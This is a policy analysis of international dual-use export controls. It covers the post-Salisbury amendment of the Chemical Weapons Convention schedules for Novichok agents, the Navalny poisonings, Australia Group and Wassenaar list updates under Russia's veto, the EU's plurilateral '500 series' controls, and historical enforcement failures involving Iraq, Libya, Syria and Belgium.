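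Controls may also help some countries to trade. Brockmann cites research, including work by Crystal Pryor and Keith Preble, suggesting that states gain economically from adopting comprehensive controls because suppliers trust them more with advanced technology. The causation could run the other way, though, since a country that expects to import more advanced technology has a reason to adopt controls first.

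The effect on weapons programmes is much harder to measure. Researchers can count refused licences, but licensing data don't show whether a refused buyer found another supplier, made the item at home or gave up. Weapons programmes are secret, and the states that adopt strict controls also differ from others in their alliances and treaty commitments. Confidence that the lists slow proliferation therefore rests mainly on individual cases and on the reasonable assumption that having to buy worse equipment from riskier sellers hinders a programme.

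### The dispute over peaceful uses

China and many developing countries object that a small group of suppliers decides what everyone else may buy. They point out that the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions commit members to cooperate on peaceful uses of the technology, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar provision. They argue that a state earns access by giving up these weapons, and shouldn't also have to satisfy a group it can't join.

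China has taken the objection to the UN General Assembly, which adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) after resolutions in 2021 and 2022, and a fourth in early December 2026. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called for an end to undue restrictions and condemned a technological "iron curtain". The resolutions are not binding. The 2024 text had 27 co-sponsors besides China, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most were developing countries, but the UN General Assembly First Committee also lists Russia among them, and Russia can veto changes to Wassenaar's lists.

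The suppliers reply that they restrict weapons programmes and leave peaceful trade alone, as the Australia Group's principles require. They can also cite the preamble of Security Council Resolution 1540, which states that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, but also that peaceful goals "should not be used as a cover for proliferation" (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

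Licensing figures partly support the suppliers' position. China was the largest destination for individual EU licences in 2024, accounting for €9.6 billion, or 36 per cent of their total value. But approvals don't show which buyers gave up or never received an offer. A university laboratory in a poor country may lose a supplier because its order is too small to justify the paperwork, and no refusal will appear in the statistics.

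The fast routes also favour rich countries. EU001 accounts for 99 per cent of trade under EU general licences, and its ten destinations are all wealthy. South Korea, India and Mexico aren't among them, although all three belong to the Australia Group. A legitimate laboratory or factory elsewhere may eventually get the same item but wait months longer for it.

The complaint about access seems stronger against controls that governments adopt to stay ahead of a rival than against the chemical and biological lists, but the two kinds of control are becoming harder to separate. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes governments increasingly creating new controls alone or outside the established groups. China also restricts exports. At a workshop SIPRI organised in Canberra in September, participants discussed how to protect Australia's military supply chains from Chinese controls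 (SIPRI 2026). China's use of controls weakens its position as a critic of export controls in general, but the objection that most countries have no vote on the suppliers' lists still stands.

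## How the chemical schedules were amended after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent left Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter seriously ill in the English city of Salisbury. The agent was one of the Novichoks, a group the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War, and it was not on any of the Convention's schedules. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied it. The Convention's members responded by making the first additions to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. The additions entered into force on 7 June 2020.

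### The procedure

Changing the main text of the treaty is very hard. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a majority of all members must vote for an amendment at a special conference, nobody may vote against it, and every government that voted for it must then ratify it. The schedules have a simpler procedure:

1. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
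2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates its consequences.
3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Executive Council, a body of 41 members, recommends that the others adopt or reject it.
4. Members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If nobody does, it stands.
5. If anyone objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of it, unless the Council recommends or the conference chooses a different period.

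The fourth step is a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. One government's objection can delay a change but not veto it, and an approved change binds the objector too. But in the Australia Group or Wassenaar, one member can block a change indefinitely.

The simpler procedure is slow even when everyone agrees. If the Council uses its full 90 days, nobody objects in the next 90, and the standard 180 days follow, a change takes 360 days plus the time needed for notification.

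### What specialists already knew

*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty. They feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. About ten years before the 2018 Salisbury attack, Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, described the agents in a memoir.

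The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered Novichok agents in 2011, but nothing came of it. The fullest account of the amendment, Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), explains that published descriptions of the agents contradicted one another and the advisers had no independent evidence to show which were right. The advisers were in much the same position in May 2018, when the Director-General asked governments to share what they knew.

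The schedules were out of date mainly because of secrecy. The new entries took effect about 27 years after the treaty opened for signature in 1993, and the formal amendment procedure took 600 days, or roughly 6 per cent of that time.

### From the attack to the new entries

Guatemala was the first member to raise a possible change to the schedules, at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft one. Neither country made a formal proposal, and the procedure can't start until a member does. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent used in Salisbury. She fell ill and died of the poisoning nine days later.

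The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October. The dates below come from Kelle and two OPCW documents, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Date | Step | Days since the attack | Days since the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 | |
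| 16 October 2018 | Joint proposal | 226 | 0 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia's rival proposal | 271 | 45 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal | 285 | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council recommends rejecting Russia's proposal | 358 | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 401 | 175 |
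| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals, after Russia drops one part | 633 | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies members | 646 | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes enter into force | 826 | 600 |

The Council backed the joint proposal by consensus in January. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Russia's own proposal had five parts. The first two covered a small part of what the joint proposal covered, and the third added one more Novichok. The fourth was carbamates, an unrelated class of chemicals that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized. Russia probably included them as a diplomatic retort as well as a technical suggestion.

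The OPCW's staff found that the fifth part of Russia's proposal didn't meet the guidelines for Schedule 1, and members of the Council could not agree on it. Because Russia had submitted the five parts together, the Council voted down all of them.

On 9 April, 85 days after the Council backed the joint proposal, Russia lodged an objection to that decision. Burundi did the same for the Council's decision against Russia's own proposal. An objection stops either an approval or a rejection from taking effect, so both proposals went to the conference in November.

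Russia suggested merging the two texts, but the joint sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal. The conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus. Russia had changed its position on the joint proposal once other members accepted the additions Russia wanted, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

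Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019, so the dispute added about 227 days. The other 373 of the 600 days came from the procedure. Another 226 days had passed before anyone made a proposal. Members could have shortened the last 180 days, but they kept the standard period even though the agent had already killed someone. Governments needed some of that time to find out whether any of their laboratories held the newly listed chemicals and to prepare declarations.

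The dispute also had the benefit of making the final list wider than the one that would have passed in April. Russia's proposal added the carbamates and the individual Novichok, neither of which the joint sponsors had suggested.

### Three hundred billion chemicals or seven

The two proposals took opposite approaches to the same two families of Novichoks. The joint proposal described each family broadly, with several places where the molecule could vary. Kelle estimates the number of possible chemicals by multiplying the options at those places:

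880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion

Even that leaves out some permitted variations, and he finds no theoretical limit once they are included. Russia's proposal covered seven chemicals in the same two families. When the OPCW's staff combined the texts, they merged the seven into the broader entries.

Russia objected that the broad wording would cover chemicals that might not be very poisonous. It almost certainly does, since the family has 300 billion possible members and nobody has ever made most of them. But including too many chemicals in Schedule 1 does little harm. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so hardly any company would have to change what it does. The American government asked its chemical and drug industries in August 2019 whether the proposals would affect them. A similarly broad family in Schedule 3 could require declarations from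 many ordinary factories.

The earlier history of the schedules also supports broad drafting. Some of the chemicals in both proposals were already in Schedule 2 because they fit an entry for a family of chemicals in the original treaty, although the negotiators had not named Novichoks. But Schedule 2 has weaker rules than Schedule 1, and the entry did not cover the agent used in Salisbury.

Broad wording can also protect secrets, because an entry for a family of chemicals reveals less than an entry for a single one. From a single-chemical entry, readers can infer that somebody considers that chemical a useful weapon, a disclosure that Western governments had worried about in the 1990s.

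The main advantage of a narrow entry is that customs officers can look it up by registry number. The joint proposal gave one example for each family and noted that neither example had a number yet. The examples received theirs before the entries took effect, but nobody could number a whole family of about 300 billion chemicals.

Laboratories have a similar problem. They normally identify a chemical in a sample by comparing it with reference data, and the OPCW keeps a database of such data for its inspectors. The Council approved data on some of the new chemicals in March 2021 and more in March 2022. A treaty can cover 300 billion chemicals with a few lines of text, but chemists have to add reference data a few at a time, so inspectors' ability to recognise the chemicals lags far behind what the law covers.

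The final text combines the two approaches. Two entries cover the broad Novichok families, one covers a single chemical, and one covers carbamates. Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the result in April 2020 but thought the single-chemical entry was too narrow. They urged members to widen it and to add more Novichoks and carbamates.

### The agent the new entries missed

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a domestic flight. He was later treated in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. OPCW experts found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but belonged to neither, so it was unscheduled, as the Salisbury agent had been at the time of that attack.

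The next Novichok known to have poisoned anyone was not among the roughly 300 billion possible chemicals that members had just listed. A faster procedure would have made no difference, because the same entries would not have covered the agent even if they had taken effect in 2018. The number of chemicals in an entry is a poor measure of its coverage, because all 300 billion are variations on two designs and a chemical based on a different design is not covered.

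It is unclear whether the poisoners chose the agent because it was unscheduled. They may have used whatever an old weapons programme had left behind, and someone planning a secret murder has little reason to care about declaration rules.

### Do the lists always trail?

Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated. The Navalny case is strong evidence for this. A government can add a chemical only after it learns of the chemical and is willing to disclose that knowledge, and a weapons programme can keep its work secret for decades.

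Control lists will probably always miss some weapons, but the 27-year delay in this case seems to have been largely the result of choices. Governments could have shared what they knew in the 1990s, accepting some risk to their sources. They could also have made a proposal in April 2018 instead of October, and listed more chemical families in 2019.

On a more hopeful reading, such gaps matter little, because the general-purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical as a weapon whether or not it is scheduled. The Salisbury attack supports this fairly well. It was illegal when it happened. The OPCW sent a team at Britain's request, and independent laboratories confirmed which chemical was used, although it was not on any schedule. The same was true of Navalny's poisoning in 2020.

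The Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that listing a chemical adds a duty to declare it and open facilities to inspection. This has had some effect on honest governments, though it is unclear how many had anything to declare. Kelle infers that some did, because the OPCW has included a number of the new chemicals in its handbook.

A duty to declare has much less effect on a government with a secret weapon. If Russia had made Novichoks as weapons, as Britain alleged, the treaty already required it to declare them, and a new entry would hardly have persuaded it to comply. The delay may even have helped such a government avoid a declaration, since Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members did not have to declare facilities for the new chemicals that they had dismantled before June 2020. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia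 announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had first developed Novichoks.

### A second test in 2026

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained a rare frog toxin, which had very probably killed him. The toxin isn't on the schedules either. Russia has said he died of natural causes.

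In 2018, Russia mainly argued that it had not carried out the attack. This time it also told the OPCW that the toxin falls outside the Convention, so the organisation could not consider the case, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The Director-General rejected this view in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). He said that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

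The five governments relied on the same principle. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's representative accused Russia of poisoning Navalny with chemical weapons twice, in 2020 and 2024, although neither substance was on a schedule at the time. The five formally asked Russia for clarification under a treaty procedure. Britain later sanctioned two Russian researchers over the toxin, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

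The criterion therefore makes the gap tolerable for deciding what is illegal, but it does less to help find a weapon before its use. An accused government can also still argue that an unlisted chemical is outside the Convention. Russia could not plausibly have argued this about ricin, a toxin in Schedule 1. Kelle had recommended that members reaffirm the criterion at their review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

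There is no public sign that any member had formally proposed another change to the schedules by early December 2026. The agenda in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), from March, contains no such item. At the annual conference in late November, China pressed Japan to speed up the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

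If the five governments are right about Navalny's death, the frog toxin would be a plausible candidate for Schedule 1, since past use as a weapon counts in favour of listing under the guidelines. A listing would settle the legal argument about this one toxin. Russia could object and delay the listing until the next conference, but could not block it if two-thirds of the members voted in favour.

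## How supplier states update their lists

The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement both change their lists only by consensus, but Russia belongs only to Wassenaar. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists that other members wanted, and a growing number of those members now control the items anyway. The Australia Group still revises its lists regularly.

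### A proposal's route through the Australia Group

The Group has a permanent meeting where national technical experts discuss developments that might help a weapons programme. Licensing and policy officials consider proposed list changes at a separate Implementation Meeting and decide on them by consensus. According to Brockmann, their decisions usually need no further approval from the plenary, the annual meeting that sets policy.

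Suppose Japan proposes to list a new kind of fermenter. Experts would discuss what it can do, and officials would argue about the wording. If the French delegation wanted to ask its manufacturers first, members could accept the text provisionally and set a deadline for objections a few weeks later. Under this silence procedure, the change passes if no government objects by the deadline, so members don't have to wait for the next meeting. A single government can block the change, unlike under the Chemical Weapons Convention's silence procedure.

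The plenary is normally in June, and in recent years members have held one smaller meeting around January. A proposal that just misses one meeting can therefore wait about half a year for the next. Brockmann lists infrequent meetings, the consensus rule and a lack of high-level political support as possible reasons why export control groups are slow to deal with new technology. He also finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of these groups at agreeing on list changes.

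Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group, provides its small secretariat and chairs its technical meetings. This makes the process simpler than in groups that rotate the work, but Australia bears most of the cost, and Brockmann warns that the other members could become complacent.

### From Bratislava to American law

In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. The Australia Group then considered adding the agents' precursors to its own control list, and its members met in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020. The silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects, ended on 28 February without an objection, and the Australia Group (2020) announced the new listings the same day.

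An Australia Group decision does not bind exporters until a government writes it into national law. The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020), added 24 precursors to the US control list and took effect on 17 June. That was 110 days after the Group's deadline for members to object and ten days after new entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took effect. Companies had until 17 August to complete shipments already on their way.

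The Convention's amendment took 600 days from proposal to entry into force, but the comparison overstates the Australia Group's speed. The Group's earlier discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell when they began, and its members could build on more than a year of argument in The Hague. The Group listed the precursors almost two years after the Salisbury attack.

The additions place little burden on exporters. The same American rule covered the MERS coronavirus and some disposable vessels for growing cells, and officials expected the whole rule to produce no more than 25 extra licence applications a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the applications they process. Members can agree more easily when so few companies stand to lose business.

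Governments don't always act this quickly. The United States published its rule on the Australia Group's June 2015 decisions a year later (International Trade Compliance Update, *US BIS amends EAR to implement 2015 Australia Group decisions and understandings*, 2016). The European Union is slower because it usually combines a year's decisions from several groups into one update. The Australia Group (2024) announced list changes at its plenary in June 2024. The EU's update for that year's decisions, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (European Commission, 2025), took effect on 15 November 2025, more than 17 months later. In the meantime, an exporter in a faster country could need a licence for a sale that a European competitor could make without one.

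### The 2026 plenary and two new adherents

The Australia Group met in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026. Members updated the lists again, and their experts discussed artificial intelligence and new ways of producing chemicals. The chair's statement names Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries whose chemical and biological weapons activities worried participants. Wassenaar could hardly publish a statement naming Russia in this way, because Russia would have to agree to it.

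Members also welcomed the adherence of Albania and Montenegro in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan's in 2015. A government adheres by notifying the chair. The members don't vote on this or verify that the government keeps its promise. In return, the government can expect briefings on list changes and help with applying them, but it gets no vote. Brockmann suspects that some governments regard this as second-class membership. Chile announced in 2022 that it would adhere, but had not sent its notification by mid-2025.

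Two countries adhered in a year, after a decade in which none did. Both are candidates to join the EU, which would require them to apply these controls anyway, so their decisions are weak evidence that adherence appeals to the developing countries that complain most about the supplier groups.

### What Russia blocked and what still passed

Wassenaar takes its main decisions at a plenary in Vienna each December. An Experts Group works on the lists during the year, while other meetings deal with general policy and with licensing and enforcement. Different countries chair these bodies. A proposed addition that fails in December often has to wait a year for another chance.

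Russia's membership did not always prevent changes. Members, including Russia, agreed on the intrusion software entry in 2013 and fixed it in 2017. Russian opposition became a serious problem after 2022. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, and the law firm Akin makes a stronger claim in Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since invading Ukraine.

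Updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists have been only partly blocked. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls adopted at the December 2024 plenary on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal alloy powders used in advanced 3D printing. Members also clarified entries on directed energy weapons, control systems for submersibles and a material used in chipmaking. The 2025 statement mentions clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and some removals, but describes nothing as a new control.

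Members keep their negotiations confidential, so there is no public record of who objected to what. The best evidence is what the others did afterwards. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, the extra controls that the EU adopted in 2025 cover:

- quantum technologies
- equipment for making semiconductors
- advanced computing
- materials and coatings for high temperatures
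- 3D printing
- some life science tools

Russia may not have vetoed every one of these entries. Another member could have had doubts about a particular entry, or its sponsors may have given up before formally proposing it. Still, it is fairly clear that members can maintain the list and occasionally add an item, but have been unable to agree on much of the newest technology.

According to an analysis by the think tank CSIS, summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), Russia values Wassenaar for the status it brings and as a way to make sure the group isn't directed against it. The veto mainly keeps the Dutch chipmaking machine off a list that many other countries copy, including some through which Russian buyers might try to obtain one. It probably does little to help Russia buy the machine from the Netherlands, because EU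 sanctions already forbid the sale.

### Controls without Russia's consent

The other members have responded with plurilateral controls, which a group of willing states adopts outside the full regime. Each government writes much the same entry into its own law, so the controls need no common decision that Russia could veto. The EU's 2025 update brought its rules closer to controls that the United States already had, according to CM Trade Law's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025).

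EU governments had a particular difficulty because their common list was supposed to follow decisions by the international groups. A member state can adopt a national list, but it applies only to that country's exporters. If the Netherlands controlled a machine and Germany did not, a buyer refused in the Netherlands could try a German supplier. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a partial remedy in EU law. The European Commission publishes the national lists together, and each member state can then decide whether to require a licence for items on another's list.

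In January 2024 the European Commission proposed uniform controls on items that most Wassenaar members supported and a few had blocked. Existing law lets the Commission amend the EU list to match commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international groups. On 23 May 2025, all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments as members of Wassenaar. The European Commission (2025) treats this as sufficient to amend the EU list, even though Wassenaar has not added the items to its own.

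The legal reasoning seems a little strained. It counts a commitment that Wassenaar failed to adopt as a Wassenaar commitment, and one of the 27 states, Cyprus, isn't a Wassenaar member. In practice this doesn't matter much, because every government whose exporters are affected had agreed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents those governments, also had two months to object and didn't.

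The new entries have numbers in a "500 series" so that exporters can tell them apart from entries agreed internationally. In 3B501, for example, which covers chipmaking equipment, the 3 stands for electronics, the B stands for production and test equipment, and the 501 shows that the control did not come from one of the international groups. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that this is the first time the EU list has included such items. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes them as responses to risks on which the groups could not agree unanimously.

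The Commission announced a second round on 14 September 2026. The round combined the international decisions of 2025 with further commitments by EU states, The Brussels Times reported. The additions include equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time, and 3D printers for energetic materials such as explosives. The round also extended the controls to more computing chips. The United States has its own, much more elaborate rules for such chips. The update took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the software company AEB.

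Britain has adopted a similar package. In October the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, alongside the changes the international groups agreed in 2025. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and these were due to take effect on 1 December, according to an updated notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *November 11, 2026* (2026).

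### Is the workaround faster?

The table shows the number of days between a decision and the national or EU rule that put it into effect. For the extra EU controls, the count starts on the day the member states informed the Commission.

| Decision | Date | Rule | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group: 24 precursors | 28 February 2020 | US, 17 June 2020 | 110 |
| Australia Group: plenary decisions | 5 June 2015 | US, 7 June 2016 | 368 |
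| Wassenaar: changes for 2024 | 5 December 2024 | EU, 15 November 2025 | 345 |
| EU states: extra controls | 23 May 2025 | EU, 15 November 2025 | 176 |
| Wassenaar: changes for 2025 | 4 December 2025 | EU, 20 November 2026 | 351 |
| Wassenaar: changes for 2025 | 4 December 2025 | UK, due 1 December 2026 | 362 |

The extra EU controls took about half as long as an ordinary Wassenaar change, but governments had already discussed them for years, and the new list came almost 22 months after the Commission's proposal of January 2024. The workaround is fast mainly compared with waiting for a country to lift its veto, which could take indefinitely long.

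Much of the delay comes from the EU's own process rather than from Russia. After the December 2024 plenary, the EU took 277 days to prepare and adopt its update and another 68 for scrutiny and publication. The European Commission could shorten the first period by issuing updates more often. It normally issues one a year, although its records show that it adopted two in 2023, in February and September. Frequent updates would give companies more changes to follow, which may be why the Commission prefers a single package. The drawback is that rules everybody has already accepted can take a year to reach technologies that change every few months.

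### Coverage, legitimacy and diverging rules

How well a plurilateral control works depends mostly on who makes the item. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, so an agreement among a few governments can cover most of the supply. Many more countries, including China, make 3D printers, so a buyer who can't get one in Europe can look elsewhere. Wassenaar members such as India, South Africa and Türkiye have no duty to follow the EU's extra entries. A full Wassenaar listing would have committed them and Russia to controlling the same items.

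Wassenaar members exchange information about exports of items on the agreed list, but this exchange doesn't automatically cover items subject only to the extra controls. States that adopt those controls can share such information among themselves, but they have to arrange it separately.

The loss of legitimacy is harder to judge. Countries outside the supplier groups can easily dismiss the 500 series as a Western project, which is harder to do with a list that Russia has accepted. Brockmann expects China's campaign at the United Nations to increase suspicion of the groups among developing countries. He also sees signs that the United States may be moving from controls that apply equally to every destination to targeted measures by a few states.

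This loss seems real but fairly small so far. China and its supporters also objected to the consensus lists, so keeping to consensus would not have satisfied them. It could grow if governments use the workaround mostly to stay ahead of a commercial rival. Neutral countries would then be harder to persuade that the chemical and biological lists, which many of the same governments maintain, serve a different purpose.

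Diverging rules already cause practical problems. Northern Ireland follows the EU's dual-use framework, while the rest of the United Kingdom follows British rules. For 11 days in late November 2026, a machine newly listed in both places could need a licence if it left from Belfast but not if it left from Glasgow, unless an older British control covered it. A gap of 11 days is harmless, but gaps of a year or more, or entries with slightly different thresholds, give a determined buyer a reason to look for a supplier under looser rules. Honest companies also have to check each order against several versions of the same rule.

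Translation errors can make a common list control different items in different languages. In July 2026 the European Commission corrected eight language versions of the EU list. In the Swedish version, the 2025 update had named the wrong type of filter in the new chipmaking entry, which changed what the entry controlled. Such mistakes are more likely when drafters add many detailed entries at once.

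### Wassenaar without Russia

Some officials would rather exclude Russia, an idea that became known as "Wassenaar minus one". American and European officials discussed the options in January 2024, according to the CSIS analysis. Expulsion is practically impossible because it would need consensus, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. Russia does not want to leave voluntarily either.

The other 41 members could instead found a new regime and let the old one fall into disuse, much as Wassenaar itself replaced CoCom. They could write new rules, such as letting a large majority add an item. But CoCom's members were allies who had lost their common adversary, while the present members are much less closely aligned. India, South Africa and Türkiye might well decline to join a body founded to exclude Russia. The new group could then reach decisions more easily but include a smaller share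 of the world's suppliers.

There are also reasons to keep Russia as a member. It is a major arms exporter, and it has at least promised to control everything on the existing lists and to exchange information about arms transfers. Members can still correct outdated entries, as they did in 2024 and 2025, which spares exporters from applying for unnecessary licences. SIPRI found no serious effort in 2025 to dismantle any of these groups and concluded that many states still value them.

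Membership may not restrain Russia much, however. SIPRI also reports clear evidence that Russia has received banned weapons from North Korea, in breach of a United Nations embargo that Russia had voted for. A government that ignores a binding embargo is unlikely to let a voluntary arrangement restrain it much. The better argument for patience is that keeping Wassenaar has few drawbacks while the plurilateral route is open, because Russia's veto can no longer prevent willing states from acting. Leaving would mean replacing a list that 42 governments have accepted with one that fewer would accept.

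Wassenaar might still not work well if Russia left, even though the Australia Group reaches consensus without Russia. Wassenaar's remaining members would still disagree about chips and machine tools, which are worth far more than the precursors the Australia Group listed in 2020 and which many Wassenaar members want to sell to China. Brockmann points out that even the Australia Group, whose members have a similar outlook, has made no major reform in the past ten years.

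The present compromise could become less stable. If each year adds entries to the 500 series but only clarifications to the list agreed in Vienna, the agreed list will gradually come to describe older technology. Controls on the newest items will then depend on national rules that no common body maintains, and a change of government in one major supplier state could be enough to stop those rules from matching.

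## Where enforcement has failed

Controls on dual-use items can fail in four main ways. The list may leave out something a weapons programme needs, officials may license a sale they should have refused, customs officers may miss an unlicensed cargo, or a government may break rules it has accepted. Some of the best-known cases combine several of these failures.

| Case | What failed |
|---|---|
| Western sales to Iraq, early 1980s | The list |
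| The Rabta plant in Libya, 1980s | A weak list, and checks that missed a false destination |
| British licences for Syria, 2012 | The licence |
| Belgian shipments to Syria, 2014–2016 | The customs check |
| Syria's declaration, 2013–2024 | The state's own compliance |
| Chlorine attacks in Syria | The state's own compliance |
| Tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine | The state's own compliance |
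| Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1980s | The licence and the customs check |
| Western parts in Russian weapons | The list before 2022; licensing and customs checks on resales since |

### Sales that broke no rule

In the early 1980s Iraq could buy much of what its chemical weapons programme needed on the open market. Brockmann recounts that the United Nations investigation that led to the Australia Group found that Iraq had obtained precursors, equipment and materials from several Western states. West German companies helped equip the main production site near Samarra, which Iraq presented as a pesticide plant. Pesticide plants use similar vessels and pumps, and few of these items needed an export licence at the time. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had made about 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents.

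Syria bought chemicals in the same way. In 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that in the 1980s British companies had probably sold Syria hundreds of tonnes of chemicals that went into its nerve agent programme. Those sales did not need a licence either.

These are clear failures of the list, because an honest exporter who checked the law would have found nothing against the sale. Governments began to close the gap in 1984, and some traders then broke the law to continue. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat went on supplying Iraq with a mustard gas precursor until 1988, and in 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Listing the chemical did not stop him, but it made the trade harder to present as ordinary business.

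West Germany's export controls were too weak to stop the company Imhausen-Chemie from helping Libya build its plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. Imhausen was at the centre of a network of suppliers for the plant, and claimed that the equipment was for a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. The controls covered some chemical equipment but left out much of the ordinary machinery and most of the planning work, and a first official check of the company found nothing wrong. German intelligence had been passing on warnings about Libya for years, but the government publicly doubted the American accusations until January 1989. The head of Imhausen went to prison in 1990 for illegal exports and tax evasion.

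Brockmann credits the Rabta affair with significantly strengthening controls on chemical weapons and their precursors. Germany made it a crime for its citizens to help build such weapons anywhere in the world, and introduced an early catch-all control. A longer equipment list would have helped only partly, since the exporter had lied about the destination. The catch-all addressed such deception, because officials with a warning from an intelligence service could now stop a sale even if the equipment was unlisted.

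### A bad licence and a missing one

In January 2012, ten months after Syria's uprising began, British officials licensed a company to sell Syria two chemicals on the Australia Group's list, sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride. The stated use was finishing aluminium for window frames and shower cubicles. The company shipped nothing, and in July the government revoked both licences because the European Union had tightened its sanctions.

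The list worked in this case, since the company had to apply for approval. The failure was in the decision to approve the exports. Syria was then outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, widely suspected of having chemical weapons, and sliding into civil war. A parliamentary committee strongly criticised the approvals. The government replied that it had no evidence that the buyer would divert the chemicals. That may well have been true, but the Australia Group's guidelines allow refusal where there is a significant risk of diversion, and the Syrian government, at war with part of its own population, could have taken the chemicals from a private factory.

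Between 2004 and 2010 Britain licensed several sales of sodium fluoride to Syria for products such as toothpaste, and the sales went ahead. There is no public evidence that any of the chemical reached Syria's weapons programme.

The Belgian case involved isopropanol, a common solvent and hand sanitiser ingredient that is on neither the schedules nor the Australia Group's list. In 2013 the EU began requiring a licence to sell it to Syria in concentrated form. Between 2014 and 2016 three Flemish companies exported 168 tonnes of it to Syria and Lebanon without applying for one. A Belgian magazine, *Knack*, and a research group, the Syrian Archive, revealed the exports in 2018 after noticing them in UN trade statistics. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted the companies and two managers, who received suspended prison sentences.

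The companies argued that they hadn't known about the rule and that customs had cleared their cargoes for years. The second point is awkward for the authorities. Customs can't open every container, so it relies on software that flags risky combinations of product and destination. If a solvent can go almost anywhere without a licence, the software won't flag it unless it has been programmed with the one country where a licence is needed. The buyers were reportedly paint makers and similar businesses, and nobody has shown that the solvent became part of a weapon. But the shipments continued for more than two years after the UN had found that sarin killed civilians near Damascus, and they were visible in trade statistics that anyone could download.

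### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away during the civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals removed in 2014 and all 27 production facilities Syria declared have been destroyed.

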